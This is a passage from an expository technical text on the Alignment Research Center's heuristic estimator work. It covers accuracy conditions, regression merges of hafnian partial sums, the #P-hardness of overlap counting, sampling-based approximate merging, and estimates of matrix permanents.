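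In 2024, Christiano and colleagues left open whether iterated estimation and error orthogonality meaningfully constrain estimators that already satisfy linearity and respect for proofs. It might be possible to give any such estimator both properties by adding special cases. If this worked for the linear-programming estimator G_lin, the modified estimator would be efficient and have all four properties, but its estimates for ordinary circuits could be as arbitrary as before.

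### Little to say about simple inputs

The second difficulty would remain even if someone found a natural way to satisfy the properties. A researcher designing an estimator needs properties that determine its estimates for simple expressions. Linearity helps, and was enough to exclude the midpoint estimator. But even the simplest equation that follows from iterated estimation or error orthogonality contains the estimator's own code, which the researcher has not yet written.

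The digit example shows how weak this constraint is. Suppose an estimator guesses 7 for each unknown digit instead of 4.5. It estimates the sum as 140 with no arguments, and as 138 given π₁₀₁. Iterated estimation only requires it to guess 140 when asked, without arguments, about its estimate given π₁₀₁. With the special-case rule, a default guess of 17 is allowed too. A Bayesian who knew that later estimates of a digit never exceed 9 could not start at 17, but an estimator can, because it has no argument establishing that limit.

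ARC describes iterated estimation and error orthogonality as primarily "soundness" conditions, which make the estimates consistent with one another. An estimator that always returns 0 can satisfy them, because they do not require it to make good use of its arguments. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a version of the principle without nested estimates, and replaced the outer estimator with an average over a known distribution of expressions. Whether the errors are predictable then no longer depends on the estimator's own estimates of them.

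## Accuracy over a distribution and the cost of combining two estimates exactly

Christiano and colleagues replaced the outer estimator with an average over random expressions Y drawn from a fixed probability distribution D, and asked whether the errors average to zero. They call the resulting conditions accuracy properties.

### Accuracy with respect to a predictor

Let f be an estimator that assigns a number f(Y) to each expression Y. Let X be a predictor, which is another number that depends on the expression and is usually easy to compute. Then f is X-accurate over D if

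E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where E is the average over D. With X = 1, the condition is 1-accuracy, which means that f is right on average. With X = f(Y), it is self-accuracy, which means that the error and the estimate have zero average product. An estimator is multiaccurate with respect to a set of predictors if it is accurate with respect to each of them. The term comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where it describes predictions that look unbiased to every statistical test in a given set.

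Suppose that D picks a random starting integer in the digit example instead of 101, and that the twenty digits are then independent and uniform from 0 to 9. An estimator that guesses 7 for every unknown digit can satisfy iterated estimation, but its estimate of 140 is 50 too high on average, so it is not 1-accurate. The estimator that moves halfway from 4.5 to a computed digit is right on average, but it is not accurate with respect to the digit itself, because the average product of error and digit is 8.25/2 = 4.125 rather than 0.

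Christiano and colleagues illustrate the definitions with expressions of the form Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal numbers (average 0, variance 1). The estimator f(Y) = 3c₂ omits the first term. It is 1-accurate because its error, 2c₁, averages 0. It is self-accurate because 2c₁ · 3c₂ also averages 0. But 2c₁ · c₁ averages 2, so f is not c₁-accurate. ARC describes an X-accurate estimator as one with "the right amount of X", and here adding the missing 2c₁ makes the estimate exact.

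This description has an exact form. If one adds cX to the estimate, the average squared error becomes

E[(Y − f − cX)²] = E[(Y − f)²] − 2c·E[(Y − f)X] + c²·E[X²].

The average squared error of f + cX is smallest when c = E[(Y − f)X]/E[X²], which is 0 exactly when f is X-accurate. So f is X-accurate if and only if adding a multiple of X cannot improve it. The same holds for several predictors. If f is accurate with respect to X₁, …, Xₘ, its error has zero average product with any weighted sum L of them. Adding L to f then increases the average squared error by E[L²], which is never negative, so it cannot improve f. Proposition 3.4 of the paper states these equivalences.

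Accuracy is not transitive, so it must be checked separately for each predictor. For example, if Y is a standard normal random variable, Y + 1 is accurate with respect to Y, and Y is accurate with respect to the constant 1. But Y + 1 is not accurate with respect to 1, because it is always 1 too high.

### Merging estimates by regression

To apply these definitions to a heuristic estimator, Christiano and colleagues had to redefine an argument as a program that the estimator runs on whichever Y it receives, because a computation of √101 gives no information about a random expression. For example, the program might compute the first of the twenty digits.

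A heuristic estimator G is X-accurate over D if some short set of arguments makes its estimates X-accurate and they stay X-accurate no matter what further arguments it receives. "Short" means that the programs take at most polynomially longer to run than computing X. Without this limit, the arguments could make G compute Y exactly.

Self-accuracy also becomes more demanding. For every set of arguments Π and every larger set Π′, the error of G(Y | Π′) must have zero average product with G(Y | Π), so the estimator's earlier estimates must not predict its later errors. This condition corresponds to error orthogonality, just as 1-accuracy corresponds to iterated estimation.

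Multiaccuracy also rules out some estimators that those two properties allow. An estimator that always returns 0 satisfies both properties, but it is not accurate with respect to any predictor that has a nonzero average product with Y. ARC therefore calls accuracy a "completeness" condition as well as a soundness condition. If G is accurate with respect to X₁ and X₂, it must be able to use each of them and must merge them when it receives both arguments.

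Least-squares regression always provides such a merge if cost is no object. Suppose that two arguments separately give the estimates g₁ and g₂. Regression finds the weighted sum f = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ with the smallest average squared error, by solving

β₁·E[g₁²] + β₂·E[g₁g₂] = E[Y·g₁]

β₁·E[g₁g₂] + β₂·E[g₂²] = E[Y·g₂].

f is g₁-accurate by the first equation and g₂-accurate by the second. Since f is a weighted sum of g₁ and g₂, it is self-accurate too. It is also the only weighted sum that is accurate with respect to both. If another weighted sum h were too, the errors of f and h would each have zero average product with f − h, which is also a weighted sum of g₁ and g₂. Subtracting one condition from the other gives E[(f − h)²] = 0, so f and h agree.

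Proposition 3.7 extends this to any number of arguments. An estimator that always merges estimates by regression is self-accurate in the demanding sense, because each earlier estimate is a weighted sum of single-argument estimates that the later estimate also uses. If the single-argument estimates form a rich set of predictors, the estimator is multiaccurate with respect to all of them.

The averages that determine the weights, such as E[g₁g₂], are difficult to compute. Estimating them by sampling expressions from D can take far too many samples. For example, suppose g₁ and g₂ are both the product of the same 40 independent standard normal numbers. Then g₁g₂ has mean 1, but its variance is 3⁴⁰ − 1, or about 10¹⁹. Almost every sample is close to 0, and the mean comes from rare, enormous values. Estimating the mean to within about 1 would take around 10¹⁹ samples.

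### A test problem with normal variables

Christiano and colleagues tested whether accurate merging is feasible on a problem with simple, natural predictors. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be jointly normal variables with mean 0, and let Σᵢⱼ be the covariance of Zᵢ and Zⱼ, which is the mean of ZᵢZⱼ. The task is to estimate the mean of the product Z₁Z₂⋯Zₙ from all the covariances.

The problem captures the main difficulty in estimating the average output of an arithmetic circuit, which combines numbers by addition and multiplication. Addition gates are easy to handle because averages are linear, so the difficulty comes from the multiplication gates.

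A theorem that Isserlis published in 1918 gives an exact formula. A pairing of the numbers 1 to n divides them into n/2 pairs, so that each number belongs to exactly one pair. For each pairing, multiply the covariances of its pairs, and then add up the results for all pairings. With four variables there are three pairings, and the average product is

Y = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃.

If all four variables are the same standard normal variable, every covariance is 1 and the formula gives 3, which is that variable's average fourth power. If n is odd, no pairing exists and the average product is 0.

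Mathematicians call this sum the hafnian of the covariance matrix. *The Second Moment of Hafnians in Gaussian Boson Sampling* (Ehrenberg, 2024) describes hafnians as counts of perfect matchings in a network whose links carry weights. A perfect matching is a way to pair off all the points of the network along its links. The permanent is a special case of the hafnian. For instance, setting Σ₁₂ and Σ₃₄ to 0 leaves Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃, which is the permanent of a two-by-two matrix. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-hard even when every entry is 0 or 1, so computing the hafnian is #P-hard too.

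The formula has 1 · 3 · 5 ⋯ (n − 1) terms, which is 654,729,075 for 20 variables and about 3 × 10²³ for 40. The natural estimates are therefore partial sums. For a set S of pairings, let X_S be the sum of the corresponding terms.

Accuracy also requires a distribution over covariance matrices. Christiano and colleagues draw each covariance between two different variables independently from the standard normal distribution. The variances on the diagonal do not affect the hafnian, so they can be large enough to make the matrix a valid covariance matrix.

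Under this distribution, every average that the regression needs is a count. Each term is a product of independent numbers with average 0 and average square 1, so the square of a term averages 1. Two different pairings differ in at least one pair, whose covariance appears only once in the product of their terms, so that product averages 0. It follows that, for any two sets of pairings S₁ and S₂,

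E[X_S₁ · X_S₂] = |S₁ ∩ S₂|,

the number of pairings in both sets, or their overlap. Because Y is the sum over all pairings, E[Y · X_S] = |S|. Each partial sum is therefore 1-accurate, since both X_S and Y average 0, and it is self-accurate, since E[Y · X_S] and E[X_S²] both equal |S|.

### Summing exponentially many pairings quickly

Some partial sums are easy to compute even though they contain a huge number of terms. Suppose that S contains the pairings that pair 1, 2, 3 and 4 among themselves, then 5, 6, 7 and 8, and so on. Each group of four has three pairings, so S contains 3^(n/4) pairings. The partial sum factorises as

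X_S = (Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃)(Σ₅₆Σ₇₈ + Σ₅₇Σ₆₈ + Σ₅₈Σ₆₇)⋯

With 400 variables, this is a sum of 3¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, but the factorised form takes only 599 additions and multiplications.

A pairing structure is a compact description of a set of pairings that allows this kind of shortcut. There are three ways to build one:

- A base structure consists of a single pair {i, j}. Its partial sum is Σᵢⱼ.
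- A union joins two structures over the same numbers, provided that they have no pairing in common. Its partial sum is the sum of theirs.
- A product combines two structures over separate sets of numbers, taking every combination of a pairing from one and a pairing from the other. Its partial sum is the product of theirs.

The size of a structure is the number of base structures, unions and products in it. Computing the partial sum takes time proportional to this size. Replacing every covariance by 1 in the same recursion gives the number of pairings. Without the condition on unions, a pairing could appear in both parts and be counted twice.

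A pairing structure therefore serves as a heuristic argument here. It specifies a manageable part of a sum that is too hard to compute in full, and by itself it gives a 1-accurate and self-accurate estimate. The open question is how to estimate the sum given two pairing structures.

### Two estimates that share one pairing

The smallest interesting case has four variables and Y = A + B + C, where A = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄, B = Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ and C = Σ₁₄Σ₂₃. One argument gives the estimate X₁ = A + B, and the other gives X₂ = B + C. Each estimate contains two pairings, and their overlap is 1 because they share only B.

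The regression equations become

2β₁ + β₂ = 2

β₁ + 2β₂ = 2,

so both weights are ⅔. The merged estimate is

f = ⅔(A + B) + ⅔(B + C) = ⅔A + 4/3·B + ⅔C,

and its error is Y − f = ⅓A − ⅓B + ⅓C. Since A², B² and C² each average 1 and products of different terms average 0, it is easy to check accuracy by hand:

- For X₁ = A + B, the average product with the error is ⅓ − ⅓ = 0.
- For X₂ = B + C, it is −⅓ + ⅓ = 0.
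- For f itself, it is 2/9 − 4/9 + 2/9 = 0.

The average squared error of f is 3 × 1/9 = ⅓. Either estimate alone omits one term and has an average squared error of 1. Adding the two estimates counts B twice and also gives an error of 1, while averaging them gives ½. Regression has the lowest error of these because it accounts for the overlap. It gives each estimate more weight than a plain average does, but not so much that the double-counted term dominates the error.

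The weights depend on the distribution as well as the arguments. If Σ₁₂ were typically twice as large, the average of A² would be 4 instead of 1, and the weights would be 8/9 and 5/9. But a heuristic estimator is supposed to work from a set of arguments about one expression, and that expression doesn't determine which distribution to use.

For two pairing structures T and U in general, the equations are

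β_T·|T| + β_U·|T ∩ U| = |T|

β_T·|T ∩ U| + β_U·|U| = |U|,

where |T| and |U| are the numbers of pairings they contain. Both of these numbers are easy to compute, so the overlap |T ∩ U| is the only obstacle. There is no way around it, because anyone who has the weights can work out the overlap. If β_U is not 0, the first equation gives

|T ∩ U| = |T|(1 − β_T)/β_U,

which is 2 × ⅓ ÷ ⅔ = 1 in the example. If β_U is 0, the second equation gives the overlap in the same way.

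### Counting the overlap is #P-hard

Theorem 4.9 of the 2024 paper states that computing the overlap of two pairing structures is #P-hard. The proof converts any 3CNF formula into two small structures whose overlap equals the number of assignments that satisfy the formula.

Each occurrence of a variable in the formula gets four points a, b, c and d. The pairing {a, c}, {b, d} represents the value 0, and {a, d}, {b, c} represents the value 1. Neither structure uses the third pairing, {a, b}, {c, d}. A formula with k clauses has 3k occurrences, so there are 12k points.

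The structure T represents assignments. For each variable, it contains a union of two options, one that sets every occurrence of the variable to 0 and one that sets every occurrence to 1. T is the product of these unions over all the variables, so with m variables it contains 2ᵐ pairings, one for each assignment. In each pairing, a variable has the same value wherever it occurs, but the clauses need not be true.

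The structure U represents satisfied clauses. Each clause has eight settings of its three variable occurrences, and seven of them make it true. U is the product, over all k clauses, of the unions of these seven settings, so it contains 7ᵏ pairings. Every clause is true in each pairing, but each occurrence is set separately, so a variable may have the value 0 in one clause and 1 in another.

A pairing in both structures gives every variable a single value and makes every clause true, so it corresponds to a satisfying assignment. Conversely, every satisfying assignment gives such a pairing. The overlap therefore equals the number of satisfying assignments.

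Both structures are small enough to write down quickly. T needs four base structures for each occurrence, or 12k in total, and U needs 42 for each clause. Both need even fewer unions and products. A fast method for computing overlaps would therefore also give a fast way to count satisfying assignments, which is #P-hard.

The familiar formula

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄)

has six occurrences and so needs 24 points. T contains 2⁴ = 16 pairings and U contains 7² = 49. The formula has 12 satisfying assignments, so the overlap is 12. Solving the regression equations with these numbers gives β_T = 49/160 and β_U = 37/40. In reverse, the weights reveal the count, since 16 × (1 − 49/160) ÷ (37/40) = 12.

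Each structure alone gives a self-accurate estimate that is quick to compute, but finding the weighted sum that is accurate with respect to both is #P-hard. If P ≠ PP, no polynomial-time algorithm can combine two such estimates exactly by regression, so regression does not provide an efficient multiaccurate estimator even for two arguments.

### Merges that are not weighted sums

The theorem does not rule out other kinds of merge, because the definition of accuracy does not require a weighted sum. One candidate is the sum over every pairing in T or U, counting each pairing once. In the example with four variables, this is A + B + C, the exact answer. The merged sum is always accurate with respect to both estimates, because its error contains only pairings that neither includes, and it is self-accurate like any other partial sum.

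The same obstacle applies to this merge, though the argument, which follows from the definitions, does not appear in the paper. If every off-diagonal entry of the covariance matrix is 1, then every term equals 1, and the merged estimate is the number of pairings in T or U. Subtracting it from |T| + |U| gives the number in both. A program that evaluated this merge quickly for every matrix could therefore also be used to count satisfying assignments quickly.

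Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can take any two pairing structures T and U and produce a polynomial-time estimator that is self-accurate and accurate with respect to 1, X_T and X_U (Conjecture 4.10). Their main evidence is that the most straightforward merge is #P-hard, but ARC notes in its summary of the paper that a more sophisticated merge remains possible.

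Conjecture 4.11 states that no polynomial-time heuristic estimator is both self-accurate and accurate with respect to the partial sum of every pairing structure, for all n. Christiano and colleagues consider this somewhat stronger, because the arguments for a structure could include advice about how to merge it with others, and nobody would have to find that advice quickly. They still expect the conjecture to hold, because the estimator would seem to need advice about every pair of structures. A short argument about a structure T cannot describe T's overlap with each of the exponentially many structures that someone might supply alongside it.

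A proof of either conjecture would prove that P ≠ PP. If P = PP, a program could count overlaps quickly and merge by regression, which would refute Conjecture 4.10. It could also compute hafnians exactly, which would refute Conjecture 4.11 because exact values are accurate with respect to every predictor. An unconditional proof is therefore out of reach at present, and a more realistic goal is a proof that assumes P ≠ PP or something similar.

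There is some reason to doubt Conjecture 4.10 as it stands. The following construction is derived from the definitions and does not come from the paper. Choose a pairing p that is in T but not in U, and a pairing q that is in U but not in T. The estimate

|T|·X_p + |U|·X_q

is accurate with respect to 1, X_T and X_U, and it does not require the overlap. By itself it is a bad estimate. In the example with four variables it is 2A + 2C, whose average squared error is 3, the same as for an estimate that is always 0. Self-accuracy excludes it, since the estimate is far too large for how little it reveals about Y.

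But one can restore self-accuracy by adding pairings that neither argument mentions. Suppose that there are eight variables and hence 105 pairings, that T contains p and r, and that U contains q and r. Let W be any 18 of the remaining 102 pairings, and let

f = 2X_p + 2X_q + ⅔X_W.

Adding X_W does not affect accuracy with respect to X_T and X_U, because W shares no pairing with either structure. The average of f² is 4 + 4 + 18 × 4/9 = 16, and the average of f · Y is 2 + 2 + 18 × ⅔ = 16, so f is self-accurate. It meets every condition in Conjecture 4.10 without using r, the one pairing that both arguments support. Its average squared error is 89, lower than the figure of about 102.3 for regression on X_T and X_U, but only because W adds 18 terms that nobody supplied.

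The same method works on the structures in the proof of Theorem 4.9. An assignment that breaks one clause provides p. For q, we can satisfy every clause but give some repeated variable different values in two clauses. (If no variable repeats, counting is easy anyway.) The 12 points of a clause have 10,395 pairings, far more than T and U use, so there is a suitable W with a compact structure, and we can find its weight by solving a quadratic equation.

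The formulas that make regression #P-hard therefore do not make every accurate merge hard. This suggests that Conjecture 4.10 needs different hard cases, or a condition that excludes such artificial merges. It does not refute the conjecture, which covers all pairs of structures, including some that may be too large to leave room for W. Conjecture 4.11 is less vulnerable to this objection, because a self-accurate heuristic estimator's error must be uncorrelated with every estimate it gave from fewer arguments, and adjusting each pair separately would not obviously achieve that.

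No proof or refutation of either conjecture appears to have been published. The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers related problems, including random permanents and random 3CNF formulas, but its goal is low average squared error over random instances rather than exact accuracy with respect to chosen predictors. An estimator can achieve that without computing an exact overlap, so success there would not settle either conjecture.

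## Approximate accuracy, and accuracy combined with non-negativity

Merging two partial sums by regression requires counting exactly how many pairings two pairing structures share, which is #P-hard. Random sampling approximates this count quickly, so Christiano and colleagues asked whether approximate accuracy would be easier to achieve. They then considered estimating the permanent of a matrix, where exact merging is easy, and found that the accurate merge can give absurd answers.

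### How much error to allow

For a number ε ≥ 0, an estimator f is (ε, X)-accurate over D if

(E[(Y − f)X])² ≤ ε² · E[X²] · E[f²].

The best multiple of X to add to f is cX, where c = E[(Y − f)X]/E[X²]. The average square of this correction is (E[(Y − f)X])²/E[X²], which the definition limits to ε² times the average square of f. If ε = 0.1, the best correction is typically at most a tenth of the size of the estimate. Setting ε = 0 gives exact accuracy.

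Requiring E[fX] to be within some percentage of E[YX] does not always relax the exact condition. If X is uncorrelated with Y, then E[YX] = 0, and any percentage of 0 is 0, so the estimator would have to satisfy E[fX] = 0 exactly.

The algorithms are randomized, so the full definition has a second tolerance, δ. An algorithm is (δ, ε, X)-accurate if it produces an (ε, X)-accurate estimator with probability at least 1 − δ.

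The definition can admit useless estimators, because a very noisy estimator has a large E[f²] and is therefore allowed a large error. In the example with four variables, where Y = A + B + C and X₁ = A + B, suppose the estimate is f = 15Σ₁₂. This estimate is useless because a single covariance is uncorrelated with both X₁ and Y. But with ε = 0.1, the left side of the inequality is 2² = 4 and the right side is 0.01 × 2 × 225 = 4.5, so f satisfies it.

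Christiano and colleagues close the loophole by also requiring f to be approximately self-accurate, meaning (ε, f)-accurate. In the example, E[(Y − f)f] = −225, and its square is 100 times the allowed 0.01 × 225². In general, an estimator that is pure noise fails this test for every ε below 1.

### Merging by sampling

Their algorithm takes pairing structures T₁, …, Tₘ and estimates how much any two of them overlap. It uses three operations that are fast for any pairing structure.

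- It counts the pairings in a structure.
- It draws a random pairing from a structure, with all pairings equally likely. At a product it draws from both parts and combines the results. At a union it chooses one part, with probability proportional to the number of pairings in it, and draws from that.
- It tests whether a given pairing belongs to a structure. At a union, the pairing must belong to one of the parts. At a product, it must split into a pairing from each part, so the test fails if any pair has one member on each side.

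For every two structures, the algorithm draws pairings from the smaller one, U, and records the fraction that also belong to the larger one, T. This fraction estimates |T ∩ U|/|U|. Multiplying it by √(|U|/|T|) gives an estimate of the correlation between the two partial sums, which is |T ∩ U|/√(|T||U|). Drawing from the smaller structure keeps the multiplier at or below 1, so multiplying never magnifies the sampling error. The algorithm then solves the regression equations with the estimated correlations in place of the true ones.

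In the two structures built from the four-variable formula, T has 16 pairings, U has 49, and they share 12. Sampling from T means trying random truth assignments and checking whether they satisfy the formula. Suppose that 72 out of 100 draws satisfy it, when the true proportion is 75%. The estimated overlap is then 0.72 × 16 = 11.52, and the weights are 0.337 and 0.921 instead of the exact 0.306 and 0.925. The merged estimate is still accurate with respect to X_T, X_U and itself for ε = 0.016.

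This does not contradict the hardness theorem. If a formula has 100 variables and only one satisfying assignment, sampling will almost certainly miss it and give an overlap of 0. The count is wrong, but the true correlation is so close to 0 that the error hardly affects the merged estimate.

### Theorem 4.15 and the smallest singular value

The algorithm's running time depends on the correlation matrix C, whose (i, j) entry is the correlation between the partial sums of Tᵢ and Tⱼ. The smallest singular value of C, σₘ, measures how close the partial sums are to being redundant. It is 0 if some weighted combination of the partial sums is always 0, and 1 if they are all uncorrelated.

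Theorem 4.15 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's output is approximately accurate with respect to 1, every partial sum and itself. Its expected running time is polynomial in 1/δ, 1/ε, 1/σₘ and the total size of the structures. The expected number of sampling rounds is at most proportional to

m²(m² + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²σₘ⁴).

The fourth power comes from two steps in the proof. Solving the regression equations involves inverting C, which magnifies errors when σₘ is small, so the estimated matrix must be within about εσₘ²/(3m) of the true one. The error of a sampled average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, so the required number of samples is proportional to 1/σₘ⁴. Because σₘ isn't known in advance, the algorithm computes the smallest singular value of its estimated matrix after every round and stops when the number of rounds is large enough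 for that value.

In the example, the correlation is 12/√(16 × 49) = 3/7. For two structures, the smallest singular value is 1 minus the correlation, so here it is 4/7. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the stopping rule requires about six million rounds. The constants are evidently conservative, since a hundred draws could work well, but six million rounds is still feasible.

The bound becomes useless when two structures are nearly identical. For example, 400 variables divided into groups of four can be paired within their groups in 3¹⁰⁰ ways. Suppose T contains all of these pairings plus one more, p, and U contains all of them plus a different one, q. Each structure has 3¹⁰⁰ + 1 pairings and they share 3¹⁰⁰, so σₘ = 1/(3¹⁰⁰ + 1), or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, and the factor 1/σₘ⁴ is about 7 × 10¹⁹⁰. The algorithm would have to draw p or q by chance even to discover that the structures differ.

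With only two structures there is an easy way around this, which follows from the definitions but is not in the paper. The estimator first takes enough samples to estimate the correlation reliably. If the correlation is within ε/2 of 1, the estimator returns the partial sum of the larger structure. That sum is exactly accurate with respect to 1 and itself, and a short calculation shows that it is approximately accurate with respect to the smaller structure, for an ε no greater than 1 minus the correlation. If the correlation is lower, σₘ is not small and the regression runs in polynomial time.

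Unlike exact regression, approximate merging is therefore feasible for any two pairing structures. Larger collections are harder because a weighted combination of many partial sums can nearly cancel even if no two of them are alike.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is a standard remedy for nearly redundant predictors. It penalizes large weights by adding a small number λ to each diagonal entry of the correlation matrix before solving the equations. This keeps the smallest singular value from falling much below λ, so the number of samples needed can depend on λ instead of σₘ.

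Christiano and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that ridge regression would produce an estimator in polynomial time that is approximately accurate with respect to 1 and every partial sum, whatever the value of σₘ. They doubt, however, that it would always be approximately self-accurate.

A weighted sum of the predictors that is exactly accurate with respect to each of them is also self-accurate. With approximate accuracy, the average product of the error with each predictor may differ slightly from zero, and the weights multiply these discrepancies. For example, let f = 1000X₁ − 999X₂, where X₁ and X₂ each have average square 1 and are so similar that f also has an average square of about 1. If the error has average products of 0.01 with X₁ and −0.01 with X₂, then f is accurate with respect to both for ε = 0.01. But the average product of the error with f is 10 + 9.99, or about 20, roughly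 two thousand times the allowed 0.01.

The ridge penalty discourages large weights but cannot forbid them, because an exact merge may require weights exponentially large in the number of structures, and an approximate merge needs larger weights as ε shrinks.

It therefore remains open whether some algorithm can always produce, in time independent of σₘ, an estimator that is approximately accurate with respect to the given partial sums and itself. ARC is not confident that this is impossible, but Christiano and colleagues expect any such algorithm to be complicated, even though the problem looks simple. They also leave open a version with richer structures, in which each pairing would have a weight and the best linear merge of two overlapping parts would replace their union.

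### Three estimates of a permanent

The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of all products of n entries with no two in the same row or column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. The determinant, ad − bc, differs only in the signs of its terms but is easy to compute even for large matrices, while computing the permanent is #P-hard. For positive semidefinite matrices, which include all covariance matrices, Christiano and colleagues cite a proof that even approximating the permanent to within a factor of e^(0.577n) is NP-hard.

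The presumption of independence suggests three quick estimates. A 3 × 3 matrix has 27 ways to take one entry from each row, and 6 of them also use three different columns. If the choice of column in each row is presumed independent of the others, the 6 products that count should be typical of all 27. The products of all 27 choices add up to the product of the three row sums, so the estimate is 6/27 of that product. For an n × n matrix, the row-sum estimate is

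E_row = (n!/nⁿ) × the product of the row sums.

This is also the average permanent of all the matrices that result from shuffling the entries within each row. The column-sum estimate E_col does the same with columns. The matrix-sum estimate ignores both rows and columns and treats the n entries as independent random choices from the whole matrix:

E_ms = (n!/n²ⁿ) × (the sum of all entries)ⁿ.

Christiano and colleagues use a distribution D that draws every matrix entry independently from the standard normal distribution. Over D, E_row is the best estimate for someone who knows which entries are in each row but not their order. It is therefore accurate with respect to every predictor that depends only on this information, including 1, itself and E_ms. The same holds for E_col with columns. When n is even, E_ms can't be negative, although the average permanent over D is 0. For 3 × 3 matrices,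 E_ms is self-accurate only after it is multiplied by ⅖.

### An accurate merge that goes negative

Merging the three estimates by regression is easy, because the averages it needs have simple formulas. For 3 × 3 matrices, E_row and E_col each have average square 4/3, and E_ms has average square 20/27. The average product of any two of the three is 8/27. The average product with the permanent is 4/3 for E_row and E_col, and 8/27 for E_ms. After multiplication by 27/4, the regression equations are

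9β_row + 2β_col + 2β_ms = 9

2β_row + 9β_col + 2β_ms = 9

2β_row + 2β_col + 5β_ms = 2.

The solution is β_row = β_col = 41/47 (about 0.872) and β_ms = −14/47 (about −0.298). No constant term is needed because all the averages are 0 when n is odd.

The weight on E_ms is negative because E_row and E_col each already contain the right amount of it. A combination that gives substantial weight to both contains too much E_ms, and regression subtracts the excess. The resulting estimate is accurate with respect to all three estimates and itself. Its average squared error over D is 3.76, compared with 4.67 for E_row alone and 6 for always guessing 0.

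For the matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros, E_row and E_col are both 0, because two of the rows and two of the columns sum to 0. E_ms is 6/729, or about 0.0082, so the merged estimate is −0.298 × 0.0082, or about −0.0025, while the true permanent is 0. The sign is the problem, because a sum of products of non-negative numbers cannot be negative, which is clear without computing it. The size of the error is unimportant and grows with the cube of the entries, so replacing the 1 with 100 gives an estimate of about −2,450. If the 1 is kept and each zero is replaced with 0.01, the permanent is positive, at about 0.0002, but the estimate is still negative.

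ARC accepts the negative estimate at first, since an estimator may be unreasonable until someone points out the mistake. But there should then be an argument that corrects the mistake without losing accuracy, keeping the estimate at or above 0 for every matrix with non-negative entries, whatever other arguments anyone adds.

Replacing negative estimates by 0 on these matrices does not work, because it raises the average estimate above the average permanent, which is 0. It also makes the estimates inaccurate with respect to E_ms, which is never negative on these matrices. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an artificial repair might exist, such as returning the same number c for every non-negative matrix and adjusting the regression weights on all other matrices to compensate. They reject this because it would discard all three estimates exactly when someone has supplied an additional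 fact.

Neyman's theorem about 0-1 boundedness concerned running time, since exact evaluation satisfies all the properties there. Exact evaluation would also be accurate and non-negative here, but nobody has found a natural way to merge the three estimates that is both. The estimates and the regression weights are all easy to compute, so running time is not the obstacle. This is weaker evidence than a theorem, and it concerns one small set of predictors.

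### The multiplicative merge

For non-negative matrices there is a natural way to combine the three estimates, which is

E_row × E_col / E_ms.

E_ms ignores the rule that the chosen entries must be in different rows and different columns. Multiplying it by E_row/E_ms corrects for the rows, and then multiplying by E_col/E_ms corrects for the columns.

For a matrix of zeros and ones, the multiplicative merge is another presumption of independence. Suppose n positions are chosen at random, allowing repeats, and all of them contain a 1. The permanent depends on how often such positions are in n different rows and n different columns. The merge follows from presuming that these two events are independent, given that every position contains a 1. It is never negative when the entries are non-negative, because all three estimates are then non-negative.

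The table compares the two merges on three matrices. The figures follow from the formulas and do not appear in the paper.

| 3 × 3 matrix | Permanent | E_row | E_col | E_ms | Regression merge | Multiplicative merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single 1, otherwise zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 | −0.0025 | 0 |
| All ones | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8.68 | 6 |
| Rows (1,1,1), (1,1,1), (1,0,0) | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.82 | 3.23 | 1.89 |

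The regression merge fails most clearly on the matrix of ones. All three estimates equal the correct value, 6, but the merge gives 8.68 because its weights add up to 68/47. Although those weights are the best on average over D, only one matrix in 512 drawn from D has nine non-negative entries, so such matrices have little influence on the weights.

But the multiplicative merge fails the accuracy conditions. It is not defined everywhere over D, because a matrix's entries can sum to 0 when its row and column sums are not 0. It is defined over matrices of zeros and ones (taking it to be 0 for the zero matrix), but it is wrong on average. For the sixteen such 2 × 2 matrices, the average permanent is 0.5 and the average merged estimate is about 0.41. Multiplying every estimate by 1.22 would fix the average, but it would also raise the estimate for the 2 × 2 matrix of ones from 2, which is correct,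 to 2.44.

Part of the shortfall arises because the random positions in E_ms can repeat. Christiano and colleagues therefore try a variant that averages over sets of n different positions. This variant is easy to compute for matrices of zeros and ones, and in the 2 × 2 case it raises the average to about 0.47. They report that it is closer to self-accurate, but not exactly self-accurate.

### Why Christiano and colleagues reject accuracy

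The permanent made them doubt that accuracy was the right property, even apart from the difficulty of computing accurate estimates. Accuracy is additive, because it depends on whether adding a multiple of some predictor would improve an estimate. It therefore favours weighted sums and rules out a multiplicative estimate of the permanent that is well justified and behaves sensibly on individual matrices. The computational results also counted against accuracy. Exact accuracy seems computationally infeasible even for two simple partial sums, and the straightforward methods for approximate accuracy fail when the partial sums are nearly redundant.

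Christiano and colleagues regard the arbitrary choice of distribution as perhaps the greatest limitation. The matrix of ones belongs to D, but it also belongs to the set of matrices whose entries are all close to 1. Over that set, the same regression would give weights that add up to about 1 and an estimate of about 6 for the permanent of the matrix of ones. To get sensible estimates for non-negative matrices, someone could use a distribution containing only those matrices, but they would still have to choose among many such distributions, each with its own weights. Christiano and colleagues consider a background distribution useful as a temporary aid, but want a property that does not need one.

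They conclude that accuracy cannot adequately replace iterated estimation and error orthogonality, though those two properties also have difficulties. They still think a good heuristic estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, but in 2024 they had no formal version of this principle that satisfied them.

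## Weaker forms of coherence that can be computed

Neyman's theorem on 0-1 boundedness and the #P-hardness of merging by regression both concern exact equations. An estimator can avoid this computational difficulty by satisfying the equations only up to a small error, or by satisfying them exactly but respecting only proofs of a simple kind.

### Sampling as an estimator

The simplest approximate estimator ignores any heuristic arguments it is given. To estimate the acceptance probability p of a circuit C, it draws N inputs at random, runs C on each, and returns the fraction that C accepts. The following analysis comes from the definitions and standard probability bounds, not from the literature on heuristic estimators.

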